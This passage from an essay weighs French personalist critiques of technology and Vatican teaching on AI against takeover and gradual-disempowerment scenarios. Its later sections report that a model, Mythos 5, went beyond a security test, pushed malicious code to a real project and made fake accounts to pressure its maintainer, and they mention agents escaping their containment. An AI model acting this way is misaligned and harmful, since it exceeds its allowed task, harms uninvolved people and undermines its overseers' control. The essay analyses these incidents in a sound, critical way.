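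People who treat human and artificial intelligence as equivalent may start to value human beings for the work they can do, and a machine may do that work better. The Vatican answers that a person's worth comes from being created in God's image and does not depend on skill, achievement or success. It applies this to an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering.

This conclusion seems to conflict with the claim that embodied, truth-seeking intelligence sets people apart, since a patient in a coma who cannot use that intelligence might then seem to count for less. The Vatican answers that the capacity belongs to human nature, whether a particular person exercises it well or badly, so the patient still has it. This answer is consistent, but it depends on accepting either a shared human nature of this sort or the belief that people are made in God's image. Mounier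 had offered unbelievers a third option, which was to affirm the value of persons as a starting point.

The Vatican also concludes that responsibility stays with people. Only a person can act freely, listen to conscience and accept the consequences, so nobody can pass the blame to a machine. Everyone who designs, sells, supervises or uses an AI system remains accountable for their part. The note admits that holding them accountable is difficult in practice, because even experts often can't reconstruct how a large neural network reached its answer. The Rome Call had asked for systems that people can explain. People can also be responsible for a system they are unable to control.

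In the practical sections of its document, the Vatican sounds much like the critics of the 1930s. It complains that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines, takes away their skills and puts them under automated surveillance. It traces this to the technocratic paradigm that Francis described in *Laudato si'*, and it fears a world so devoted to efficiency that eventually "the cost of humanity must be cut". It opposes scoring people on their past behaviour because a score leaves no room for mercy or a change of heart.

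The Vatican's rule that decisions about a patient's treatment should never pass from humans to AI is too sweeping. Many people with diabetes wear a pump whose software adjusts their insulin every few minutes, even while they sleep, and they would be worse off if a doctor had to approve each dose. The rule makes better sense for decisions such as ending treatment, where someone has to weigh what the patient's life is like.

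### Weapons and human survival

The Vatican discusses human extinction in its note's pages on war. It first repeats Francis's warning that people who fight by remote control see less of the devastation they cause and feel less responsible for it. Bernanos had said the same about the airman with clean cuffs. The Vatican also argues that lethal autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without direct human intervention, could set off an arms race and make war easier to wage, when it should be a last resort. Francis wanted their use banned, and the note quotes his statement to the G7: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

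The main reason for the ban is that such a weapon lacks moral judgement. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might one day keep to the laws of war better than soldiers do, since a robot doesn't panic or take revenge. The Vatican's objection would still apply, because a soldier can refuse to fire on a family, and a court can try him if he does fire, but a drone can neither refuse nor be tried. Still, if the drones really did kill fewer civilians, the Vatican would need to explain why a ban was worth the additional deaths, and the note doesn't do so.

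The Vatican thinks it is "a small step" from these weapons to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" because the technology could act in ways that threaten whole regions or even humanity, and it says this danger "demands serious attention". In the next paragraph, however, it calls these risks theoretical and says the "more immediate and pressing concern" is that malicious people might misuse AI. Its reason is that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, but history is full of atrocities that people have committed with the power they had.

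Past atrocities are good evidence that people will misuse AI, but they are not evidence about a danger that has never existed before. If AI's future abilities are unpredictable, nobody can be sure that this danger is remote. The Vatican's word "immediate" also refers to a danger's timing, not its size. It may be right to address immediate dangers now and still be wrong to put off preparing for a larger one.

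Official Catholic teaching therefore takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously while denying that machines are persons. These positions are compatible, since a virus can kill millions without being a person. Many of the French campaigners wrongly treat the fear of dangerous machines as a belief that machines are alive.

The note comes closest to describing a takeover scenario in its pages on responsibility, well before those on war. The Vatican writes there that as AI systems become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". It adds that the systems ultimately pursue goals that human beings have given them. But in a takeover scenario the system may also be pursuing a goal its owners gave it, so the goal's human origin does not guarantee that people will like the means. The Vatican partly recognises this when it asks how to ensure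 that AI systems work for people and not against them.

### Leo XIV and the call to "disarm" AI

Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject more authoritatively in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), subtitled "on safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026 and presented it at the Vatican ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). 15 May was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had defended industrial workers. By choosing that date, Leo XIV placed AI in the Church's teaching on labour as well as its teaching on technology.

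At the presentation, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". The St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be ‘disarmed’ for humanity’s sake* (2026) reports that he came to this view after talking to industry leaders, and that he had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. The Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026) adds that he was troubled by algorithms that can deny people healthcare, a job or security based on prejudiced data. He admitted that "disarmed" was a forceful word but said that the moment required it, and he recalled the Church's long support for nuclear disarmament.

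The encyclical defines the word more mildly, as quoted in *‘AI needs to be disarmed’* (2026): "To disarm does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity." This could cover an army that uses AI to rule a province, an office where nobody dares to overrule the software, or a system that its makers can no longer switch off. Such a broad definition suits a letter to the whole Church, and it lets Leo bring together dangers that campaigners in France usually set against each other. But each danger would need a different remedy, since an appeals court can restore a refused benefit but cannot stop a weapon that its operators can no longer control.

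The comparison with nuclear weapons is also difficult to apply to autonomous drones. Inspectors can count missiles, and a state needs large plants to make the material for a warhead. A drone that picks its own targets may differ from a piloted one only in its software, which its owner could change after the inspectors leave. Large computing centres are easier to find, so a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful systems would resemble nuclear arms control more closely than a ban on autonomous drones would.

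In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, written for readers interested in arms control, Cusimano Love (2026) focuses on who should act, and interprets Leo as wanting citizens, the people who build AI, governments and international bodies all to take part so that a technical elite does not make the crucial decisions alone. Cusimano Love argues that the US government has largely given up its own role in setting safeguards.

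Some of that elite attended the launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) shows Leo greeting Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Éric Sadin, who thought engineers and entrepreneurs were judging their own work, would have seen this as a repeat of the Rome Call's mistake. The objection has some merit, since a company gains respectability from appearing beside a pope. But Leo said people in the industry had helped convince him that the danger was grave, and he could hardly have learned as much about unreleased systems from anyone else.

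### Which personalism stands behind these texts

In places, *Antiqua et Nova* resembles the French writers of the 1930s and 1940s so closely that a reader could easily assume it borrowed from them. The Vatican rejects any attempt to identify a unique person with a set of data, and Mounier would have rejected it too. The note warns that people may set aside whatever they cannot compute, then forget it and finally deem it irrelevant. Mounier had described almost the same three stages in his lecture on machines. Francis distinguished choosing from deciding, a point Ellul had made about computers in 1977. The note's warning that people may worship AI, and so become slaves to their own work, recalls what Ellul wrote about the sacred.

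But the text never mentions Mounier, Maritain or Ellul, and its notes mostly cite other sources. One note quotes Leo XIII, who wrote in 1891, four decades before *Esprit* existed, that nobody may violate human dignity with impunity. Others cite Aquinas and the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965.

The Vatican's note often cites John Paul II, including seven of his encyclicals. Before he became pope, as Karol Wojtyła, he taught philosophy in Poland and developed his own personalism, drawing on Aquinas and the German philosopher Max Scheler. In *Love and Responsibility* (1960), he argued that nobody may treat a person merely as an object to use. Mounier visited Poland in 1946 and had Catholic readers there, so he may have influenced Wojtyła, but Wojtyła did not need him to reach this principle. Wojtyła also helped draft the Second Vatican Council's document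 on the modern world, which the note cites repeatedly.

Maritain's influence is indirect but easier to establish. Lesch traced the Church's word "integral" to him, and Pope Paul VI, who admired him, cited him in a 1967 encyclical on the development of poor countries. The Vatican now says that AI should serve "integral human development". So one French personalist did shape the Church's vocabulary, and his thought was the closest to Aquinas and the furthest from that of the friends in Bordeaux.

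In its closing reflections, the Vatican quotes Bernanos on people who learn from childhood to desire only what machines can give. It takes the sentence from a 1944 article, "La révolution de la liberté", rather than from *La France contre les robots*, where it also appears. Just before this it quotes Nicolas Berdyaev, a Russian Orthodox philosopher who lived in exile near Paris and wrote for the first issue of *Esprit*. Berdyaev thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". Both quotations link the text to the French milieu, but they come after the main argument, which would stand without them.

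The choice of quotations suggests something about the Vatican's position, since Bernanos and Berdyaev both put the fault in human beings. The note says that technology is not neutral, because its products carry the outlook of the people who make and own them. But it also calls AI an extension of human power, "like any tool", and assumes that families, companies and governments can each direct it at their own level. It does not include Ellul's claim that nobody steers technique as a whole. Francis even hoped to make AI a "bulwark" against the technocratic paradigm, which Ellul would have considered self-defeating.

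### Human uniqueness and the power of machines

An account of what makes human beings unique does not limit what machines can do. The Vatican nearly admits this in a footnote on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to perform any task that human intelligence can. It writes that such a system would remain "functional" even if it appeared truly intelligent. No performance could then count against the Vatican's view, and for the same reason the view gives no grounds for predicting what machines will be able to do. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. Submarines can sink ships even if there are excellent reasons for saying that they can't swim.

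A few of the Vatican's statements sound like predictions. It says that AI's mathematical framework imposes "inherent limitations", but it names no useful task beyond them. It also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. This caution is wise, and Mathieu Guillermin would have done well to show some of it in Bordeaux.

A Catholic could fairly reply that the doctrine is meant to address what people owe each other and who must answer for what a machine does, not to forecast anything. Better machines don't change its answers to those questions. One strength of the doctrine is that it doesn't make human worth depend on AI failing at some task, so a believer can accept the most alarming estimates of what AI will do without giving up any part of it.

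Denying that machines are persons may also help people to keep control of them. The Vatican warns that talking about AI in human terms blurs the line between people and machines, and that lonely people are turning to programs for companionship. A man who believes that a chatbot loves him may give it his savings or passwords, or campaign against the company that wants to switch it off. He is safer if he thinks of it as a tool. However, the Vatican's grounds for the denial are open to dispute. It argues that no AI can feel empathy because emotions involve the whole person, and the body is central to them. A philosopher who thinks that feelings depend on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, will not accept this, and no test of the machine's behaviour could settle the dispute on the Vatican's own terms.

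The doctrine is hardest to apply in the economy, where employers mostly pay for performance. The Vatican recognises that human labour may lose its market value as AI improves. It wants AI to assist workers, not replace them, because it regards work as a way for people to grow and take part in society. But an employer who keeps people on when a machine is better and cheaper will lose business to one who doesn't, so an appeal to conscience is unlikely to be enough. A guaranteed income, like the one Charbonneau and Ellul supported in 1935, would follow more directly from the idea that worth does not depend on what a person can do. It would provide for people whose work nobody wants to buy, though it would not give them the part in society that the Vatican thinks they get from working.

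## The charge that this tradition is nostalgic or reactionary

The Vatican defends the dignity of embryos as well as of the unemployed, and many secular readers suspect that critics of technology, especially Christian ones, want to restore an older social order. This suspicion combines three accusations: that these writers held reactionary politics, that their ideas lead to such politics, and that the right uses their ideas today. A writer's politics and admirers can't make an argument false. They can only give readers a reason to check what the writer asked them to take on trust. The second accusation, if true, is more serious because it concerns the ideas themselves.

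Calling someone nostalgic is a weaker charge than calling them reactionary. A person who misses the hedges and horses of their childhood village is nostalgic, but they are reactionary only if they also want to restore the landlord's authority.

### Bernanos and Drumont

The best evidence for the charge comes from Bernanos's early life. As a student he belonged to the Camelots du roi, the young royalists who sold Action française's newspaper and fought for the movement in the streets, and he was imprisoned in Paris in 1909. In 1931 he published *La Grande Peur des bien-pensants* ("The Great Fear of the Right-Minded"), an admiring life of Édouard Drumont, whose bestseller *La France juive* (1886) had blamed Jews for nearly everything Drumont disliked about modern France. Bernanos presented him as an honest man who had defended the poor against money while respectable Catholics kept quiet.

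Bernanos's later record is much better. He sympathised at first with the 1936 rising against the Spanish Republic, and one of his sons joined the Falange, the Spanish fascist party. Then he saw the killings in Majorca and denounced them. From Brazil he attacked the Vichy government, which Maurras supported and which was turning much of Drumont's programme into law. In 1944 he wrote that the word "antisemite" horrified him more and more, and that Hitler had dishonoured it for ever. But "dishonoured" implies that the word once had some honour to lose, and Bernanos never disowned Drumont.

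Only part of *La France contre les robots* depends on Bernanos's reactionary politics. Drumont needed a culprit to explain what had gone wrong, but Bernanos's account of profit works without one. His argument about fingerprints doesn't depend on Drumont either, and the best evidence for it is Vichy's treatment of the Jews. But his picture of old France as a school for free men came from his royalism, and he offered little evidence for it, so his politics are a good reason to distrust that part of the book.

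### The personalists and fascism

In *Ni droite ni gauche* ("Neither Right nor Left", 1983), the Israeli historian Zeev Sternhell made the broader accusation that France had produced its own fascist ideology. He described its core as a revolt against liberalism and materialism that claimed to stand beyond right and left. On this view, Mounier's *Esprit* did harm, even though it was not a fascist review, by teaching educated young people to despise parliamentary democracy when it badly needed defenders.

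John Hellman, a historian at McGill University, had published a critical study of Mounier two years earlier, and later wrote books on Ordre nouveau and on Uriage, a school near Grenoble that trained leaders for the Vichy regime. Critics could point to the conduct of both groups. In an open letter to Hitler in November 1933, Ordre nouveau expressed some respect for the Nazi revolt but condemned what the Nazis had made of it. Mounier went to a conference in fascist Rome in 1935. In late 1940 he got Vichy's permission to resume publishing *Esprit*, and he lectured at Uriage.

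Mounier's defenders reply that his 1936 *Manifeste* had rejected fascism, and that he was trying to influence young people who would otherwise have heard only from the regime. Vichy evidently did not regard him as an ally, since it banned *Esprit* in August 1941 and imprisoned him the following year. Many of the Uriage staff later joined the Resistance. The historian Michel Winock and others also objected to Sternhell's definition, which treats almost anyone who rejected both liberalism and Marxism as halfway to fascism.

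Members of these groups responded to Vichy in different ways. Jean Jardin, who had belonged to Ordre nouveau, ran the private office of Pierre Laval, Vichy's head of government, in 1942. He also sheltered his old colleague Robert Aron, who was Jewish. This suggests that the groups' ideas in 1933 had little influence on what their members did in 1942.

Sternhell's criticism does apply to one of the arguments, however. The personalists tended to treat liberalism, fascism and communism as closely related, and this misled them in 1939, as Charbonneau's reluctance to fight shows. The criticism of technique does not depend on that tendency. A benefits office can treat people as files even in a democracy, but living in a democracy is still far better than living under fascism or communism.

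The dispute has mostly concerned the Paris reviews, not the friends in Bordeaux. The Vichy government dismissed Ellul from his university post in 1940. In 2001 Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, named him Righteous Among the Nations for helping Jews.

Ellul's later politics are more contested. In 1983 he wrote in the Protestant weekly *Réforme* against giving Islam an established place in France. He also wrote a preface for *The Dhimmi*, a book about non-Muslims under Islamic rule by Bat Ye'or, who later popularised "Eurabia", the idea that European leaders are handing the continent over to Islam. Ellul died a decade before her book on Eurabia, so he can't be held responsible for its argument. But he did write about Islam as if it were one unchanging thing. The best objection comes from his own idea of the person, which rules out treating a Muslim shopkeeper in Bordeaux as a specimen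 of a type, just as Mounier refused to treat Bernard Chartier as one. Ellul's theory of technique neither implies his views on Islam nor depends on them.

### Whether the ideas lead to the right

The philosopher Simone de Beauvoir thought that fear of the future was a mark of the right. In *El pensamiento político de la derecha*, the Spanish edition of a 1955 essay, she argued that the middle class sensed it was finished and mistook its own end for the end of humanity. She borrowed Mounier's reading of the Apocalypse as a poem of triumph, and added that frightened intellectuals turned it into a song of horror because they would rather condemn humanity to nothingness than question themselves.

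Her explanation fits Thierry Maulnier, a former member of the Jeune Droite, whom she quotes complaining that Marxism wanted his death. It fits Charbonneau and Ellul poorly, since they attacked comfort, security and rising output, which the middle class had and meant to keep. She also quotes the novelist Jules Romains, whose case suggests that a man could be at ease with modern crowds and still be on the right. He had found the Coney Island crowds reassuring, but by 1952 he was writing that civilizations had survived by preserving the inequalities they had built up to their own advantage.

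Beauvoir concedes in passing that technical progress had proved more threatening than promising, and that people had learned to devastate the earth instead of fertilizing it. If so, the middle class had something real to fear, even if it also feared for its property.

Luc Ferry, a philosopher who later became education minister, attacked a premise rather than a motive in *Le Nouvel Ordre écologique* (1992). *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique* (Flipo, 2014) sets out Ferry's argument and responds to it. Ferry argued that people in traditional societies took their way of life as given, by God or by custom, and became free by breaking with it and making something else, so freedom depends on artifice. A woman who takes the contraceptive pill, for example, uses an artificial product to decide what nature and her husband once decided for her. Ferry concluded that hatred of artifice is hatred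 of humanity, and that people who criticise the modern world as a whole want to return to a fixed order.

The philosopher Dominique Bourg argued in 1996 that nobody can set humanity against technique, because human beings have never lived without tools. He called Ellul's technophobia "extravagant and dangerous" and linked it to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, and through him to Nazism.

Flipo replies that nobody held the view Ferry and Bourg are refuting. Ellul, Charbonneau and the Austrian-born critic Ivan Illich did not condemn technique in itself, and Ellul described the technical system as a recent development. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici said that the question was which science and which technique to choose. Flipo redirects the accusation at people who treat one path of technical development as the only rational one, arguing that they have made it sacred and refuse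 to let others question a given order. He also notes that the Nazi regime glorified technology. Even Ferry, in the last pages of his book, allows that nature has an order people did not make, and that they may have duties towards it.

This reply answers the charge as Ferry and Bourg made it. The link with Heidegger is particularly weak, because Ellul had finished his main book in 1949, four years before Heidegger gave his famous lecture on technology. But Flipo is too gentle with Heidegger when he says that Heidegger held a Nazi party card "temporarily", since Heidegger held it from 1933 until 1945.

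Flipo's defence also gives up some of the pessimism that most readers have found in Ellul's theory. If technique is autonomous because people worship it, as Flipo says, its autonomy could end when they lose their faith.

François Jarrige, quoted in a 2016 La Vie des idées review of his history *Technocritiques*, found that very diverse authors and groups took up criticism of technology. This suggests that such criticism doesn't reliably lead to the right. The strength of the charge depends on a critic's grounds for setting limits. Ferry's argument doesn't apply to Charbonneau, who wanted people to choose their own limits. It is a much stronger objection to critics who say that nature has already set them.

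### Children, clinics and the natural order

French anti-industrial groups have argued over this difference for more than ten years, mainly about assisted reproduction. In 2014, during the dispute over same-sex marriage, Alexis Escudero published *La Reproduction artificielle de l'humain* with a small Grenoble press. The book's conclusions, on the website of Pièces et main d'œuvre, state that industry is sterilizing the population with chemicals, and that fertility treatment for everyone is therefore "the future to which we are condemned". They add that such treatment does not make sexual minorities and majorities equal, but makes everyone submit to doctors, the state and the economy.

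This is recognisably Charbonneau's argument that repair leads to control. Pièces et main d'œuvre insist that they oppose artificial reproduction "for gays or straights", single or in couples, and they cite an international feminist network that fought "dehumanizing technologies" in the 1980s. In another text they call artificial reproduction the current stage of eugenics, and invoke Charbonneau's *Le Feu vert* against ecologists who accept it.

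Sabbah, Desquesnes and Brier (2024), who organise a book festival in Dijon, oppose nuclear power and mostly distrust smartphones, but they find this line of writing unbearable. In *Casser leurs machines, fabriquer les nôtres*, they suggest that doctors invented assisted reproduction for heterosexuals, and point out that hormone treatments were developed with the contraceptive pill before transgender people used them. They conclude that it is historically wrong to present feminists and transgender people as the vanguard of the machine. They also argue that criticism of technology must never rest on a "natural order", even by implication, because that idea always brings with it a justification of social ranks.

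"Always" is too strong, since a Catholic may believe in a natural order and still want equal wages. But their historical point is a good one, and it bears on whether the argument is true. An objection to clinics that select embryos applies first to heterosexual couples, the only people France allowed to use them until 2021. Yet the subtitle of Garcia's *Les acceptologues* (2023) puts "gender minorities" at the service of manufacturing children. Nothing in the criticism of technique explains why he singles them out.

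Sabbah and colleagues also criticize the other side. An anonymous brochure had described the "reactionary shipwreck" of the anti-industrial movement, and they complain that its writers hunted for damning quotations and counted as anti-industrial only the people who had supplied some. That leaves out squatters, repair workshops and the campaigners who occupy building sites, so the brochure's conclusion results partly from its choice of sample. They also object to calling opponents fascists merely because one can't stand them.

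Collectif Ruptures' *Qui a peur de la critique anti-industrielle ?* is another reply to the brochure, from a group that formed in 2021 to protest against the Covid health pass. The collective approves of avoiding ties with far-right intellectuals, but refuses to shun a source merely because it once cited someone who once said something objectionable. That refusal is sensible. The collective also argues that "reactionary" properly describes followers of Joseph de Maistre and Louis de Bonald, who wanted to restore a society of fixed ranks after 1789, and that it is absurd to apply the word to the heirs of a revolutionary movement. This appeal to ancestry is a weak defence, because a group can descend from the rebels of May 1968 and still say something reactionary about lesbian mothers.

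### Shared words and Regnauld's complaint

Right-wing websites have started writing about AI in terms that Bernanos would have recognised. In *L'IA vous inquiète ?*, on Boulevard Voltaire, Lombard (2026) recommended a book on the subject, with a summary saying that AI's productivist or transhumanist promises hide "a dehumanizing monster" that people must urgently resist. In *Le dernier prompt humain*, on the Breton nationalist site Breizh-info, Le Gall (2026) observed that people discuss AI as a technical revolution, an economic opportunity or an arms race, and promised to consider what AI is making of us.

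The feminists of the 1980s had also used the word "dehumanizing", so it does not identify anyone's politics. Its vagueness is a problem, because its meaning depends on what a writer thinks a human being is. Mounier emphasized freedom and commitment, but a nationalist may emphasize roots and ancestry instead. Mounier's principle that no nation may use a person as a mere means rules out part of the nationalist version, but he refused to define the person, which makes the word easier for others to borrow.

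Anti-industrial writers have an answer to the charge that they share ground with the far right. A text published by Pièces et main d'œuvre says that the far right, historically and today, is much more technologist than ecologist. This is partly true. Much of today's right does like technology, and Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, mentions a French investor who promised to favour entrepreneurs with an IQ above 130. But the far right has also made use of love of the land, as when Marshal Pétain told the French that the soil does not lie.

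Guillaud was reviewing *La sommation technologique* by Irénée Regnauld, which La Fabrique published on 11 September 2026, the same day as Lombard's article. Most of Regnauld's first chapter is about the technological right. In his introduction for La Fabrique, he uses "reactionary modernism", the historian Jeffrey Herf's term for Germans who combined hatred of liberal reason with a cult of technology. His second chapter is about critics on his own side. He thinks some of them quietly aim for a break with industrial modernity, which leaves some room for nostalgia and for capture by the right. He also criticizes those who ask only for a halt to AI and don't challenge capitalism.

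Regnauld says he wants to make these critics less vulnerable, not disqualify them, so his complaint about nostalgia concerns strategy. Openness to the right could lose a movement its allies, but it wouldn't make the movement's claims about data centres false. He would prefer democratic control over how engineers design technology, with unions and public services involved, and a right not to digitize some activities. His proposals are more specific than anything in Bernanos and not far from the ascetic city of 1935, which also needed institutions to decide how much was enough.

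His point about capitalism bears more directly on whether the critics are right, because it concerns causes. As Guillaud summarises the book, Regnauld attributes digital surveillance in France to a state that has long kept files, extended police powers and hunted down benefit claimants, rather than to technological determinism. If he is right, voters could remove much of the harm by changing the state's aims. Ellul would count the files as a technique, whoever keeps them. Regnauld accepts part of this. Left-wing "accelerationists" wanted to take over capitalism's machines and run them for everyone, and he criticises them for assuming that such machines are neutral.

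Two historians, Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026), replied in the ecological review *Terrestres* that October. *Qu’est-ce que la technocritique ?* returns to the foundations of technocriticism and brings the discussion back to the materiality of technologies. Materiality matters because some effects of a machine don't depend on who owns it. A data centre under the democratic control Regnauld wants would use as much electricity as a private one of the same size doing the same work, and its chips would come from the same mines. Its new owners could decide to build fewer data centres, and a critic of technique could support that decision without nostalgia.

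## Mechanized people or acting machines

Even if the charge of nostalgia fails, these writers may have looked for the danger in the wrong place. The table compares their answers with two current positions and a takeover scenario.

| | Source of the danger | What machines do | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernanos | People who obey and want only what machines supply | Supply the wants and let people kill at a distance | Since the first textile machines | Inner life and a revolt of the young |
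| Mounier | Everything that lets people forget each other, and the atomic bomb | Mostly good, after a bad start | An early stage that should pass | Responsibility and another economy |
| Ellul | Efficient methods that nobody steers as a whole | Form one part of technique | Since the nineteenth century | Non-power and hope in God |
| Charbonneau | Growth, then the repair of its damage | Give people power faster than foresight | Now, and worse as resources run short | Limits that people choose |
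| Hiatus coalition | Companies and governments that impose AI | Degrade work, watch people, use up resources | Now | Drastic limits on use |
| The Vatican | People who misuse AI or treat persons as things | Extend human power | Misuse now, existential risk perhaps later | Human responsibility and treaties |
| Takeover scenario | An AI system that pursues a goal against its operators | Act | Later, perhaps suddenly | Controllable systems, or none |

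Only in the last row does a machine act against the people who run it. Campaigners who prefer to talk about present harms seldom set out their reasons as an argument, but a reader can assemble one from the tradition:

1. Machines have no ends of their own.
2. Technical power works through human consent.
3. Talk of apocalypse excuses inaction, or flatters the companies that build the machines.
4. The loss is gradual and already under way.
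5. So people should attend to AI's present harms and leave takeover scenarios aside.

Ellul comes closest to holding all four premises. In 1977 he thought that people set the computer's goals, and he compared films about evil machines to a diversion during a siege. But he never drew the conclusion, and in 1988 he advised people to treat the worst as probable. Bernanos and Charbonneau mainly supply the claims about consent and gradual loss. Mounier supplies the complaint about apocalypse, though he was writing about the atomic bomb, which he took very seriously. The Vatican says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals people have given them, but also says that existential risk demands attention. Cédric Mulet-Marquis, who called the proposed moratorium a diversion, relies on the claim about consent and the complaint about apocalypse, and declines to discuss what machines can do.

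### Whether harm requires ends

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

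In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The run caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), but the institute still treated it as serious.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the episode in a simulation, where no action could affect anyone. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all sixteen, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also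 added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack, possibly in part because it more often suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. In one case, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid inferences that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which was convenient for finishing the task.

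This probably does not show that Mythos 5 had ends in the personalist sense, because such an end belongs to someone who freely adopts it and could be ashamed of it. In a weaker sense, anything that tries another route when blocked has a goal. Mythos 5 had a goal in this sense, since the need for the maintainer's approval was an obstacle and the model manufactured pressure to get it.

The goal may well have come from people. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, about an earlier Anthropic model, quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model's worrying actions were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, and did not serve a hidden goal. If that is also true of Mythos 5, a personalist can say that the machine had no end of its own, but this makes no difference to the maintainer. The premise that machines have no ends is plausible in Mounier's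 sense of "ends", but in that sense it does not rule out the harm. To rule out the harm, it would have to mean that machines cannot pursue goals, which is false.

A follower of Ellul might claim that the incident confirms his account. Caraco quotes Benoît Sibille, one of Ellul's recent interpreters, who says that modern techniques are "pure means, means without end". Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, reads Ellul's automatism strictly, so that the most efficient method leaves no personal decision to make. Ellul wrote that morality judges moral problems and has no bearing on technical ones. Mythos 5 behaved rather like this, since it answered a moral question correctly and then ignored its answer once it was back at work. The researchers suggest, more cautiously, that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over less reliably to long,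 difficult tasks than to direct questions. The resemblance still counts in favour of Ellul's account of technical work, but he had engineers and officials in mind, and he left the decisions to them.

Heystee remarked in 2023 that no particular machine had yet "defiantly resisted us in a significant way". The incident does not quite refute this, because Mythos 5 exceeded its task but did not refuse an order to stop. The three runs in which it ignored a written prohibition come closer, but they were simulated, and the prohibition appeared in the model's own summary, where an operator would not normally put one.

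### Consent and who can withdraw it

Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century magistrate in Bordeaux, argued that a tyrant has only the strength his subjects lend him and would fall if they stopped serving. The critics of technique make a similar argument about machines. Heystee calls people "willing contributors" to the technological society, whose schools train accountants, physicians and bureaucrats to work as efficiently as possible. Managers also choose to buy software that ranks their staff.

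People also made the decisions that led to the July incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what they can do. But nobody at the institute had consented to more than a test, certainly not to an attack on a stranger, and the maintainer had not consented to any of it. In another case described by Scientific American, agents built by OpenAI found their own way out of the environment meant to contain them, so even the decision to connect them was not entirely human.

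The premise has a larger problem than these incidents. La Boétie's argument is hopeful because a ruler who needs his subjects has to fear their refusal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and that they can hesitate, desert or join a coup. AI could do much of that work. Bernanos's airman obeyed, but he could have refused to take off. If technical power has so far worked through human consent, machines that make that consent unnecessary are a reason to worry.

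### Apocalypse as an alibi

Gabriel Azaïs sees a "millenarian fantasy" in the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause, but in the same passage he asks whether such an unreliable technology presents "perhaps even a threat to humanity". Mulet-Marquis, in an essay for Pièces et main d'œuvre, makes the more interesting complaint that constant noise about AI's prospects, beneficial or harmful, helps to impose AI on people's minds as an accomplished and irreversible fact.

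This can happen. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful, and investors may hear only that part. Anthropic's account of its model's misconduct is harder to read as an advertisement, since few customers want software that invents people to achieve its goals, and AISI has no model to sell. AISI responded to the incident by tightening the security of its tests and monitoring them. In this case alarm led to practical action, much as it did for the chemist Harold Urey when he campaigned for control of atomic energy.

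Talk of present harms can also be an alibi. A company can commission an audit of bias in its recruitment software, publish the results with regrets, and go on training a system that nobody knows how to control. Mounier's complaint is a reason to ask who is speaking and what they do next, but it can't be used to determine which danger is real.

### A gradual loss without a revolt

The premise that the loss is gradual and already under way is the best supported of the four. Translators have lost work, and public offices have shut out people who cannot use a website. But a harm that starts slowly may still end in catastrophe, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this could happen without any machine seeking power.

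Kulveit and colleagues begin with the example of buying coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas mostly work for their own reasons, yet a customer can reliably buy a cup. The economy seems to meet her needs because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century.

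Economies, cultures and states therefore serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on them. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets its AI systems decide. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is already true of some governments funded by oil. Harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited how much they could harm those followers, but AI systems could sustain an ideology without them.

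Each change makes the others harder to resist. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the money lobbying against laws that protect jobs. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but can no longer direct anything important. In the worse one, people struggle to feed themselves because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, even though the economy is growing fast by the usual measures. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

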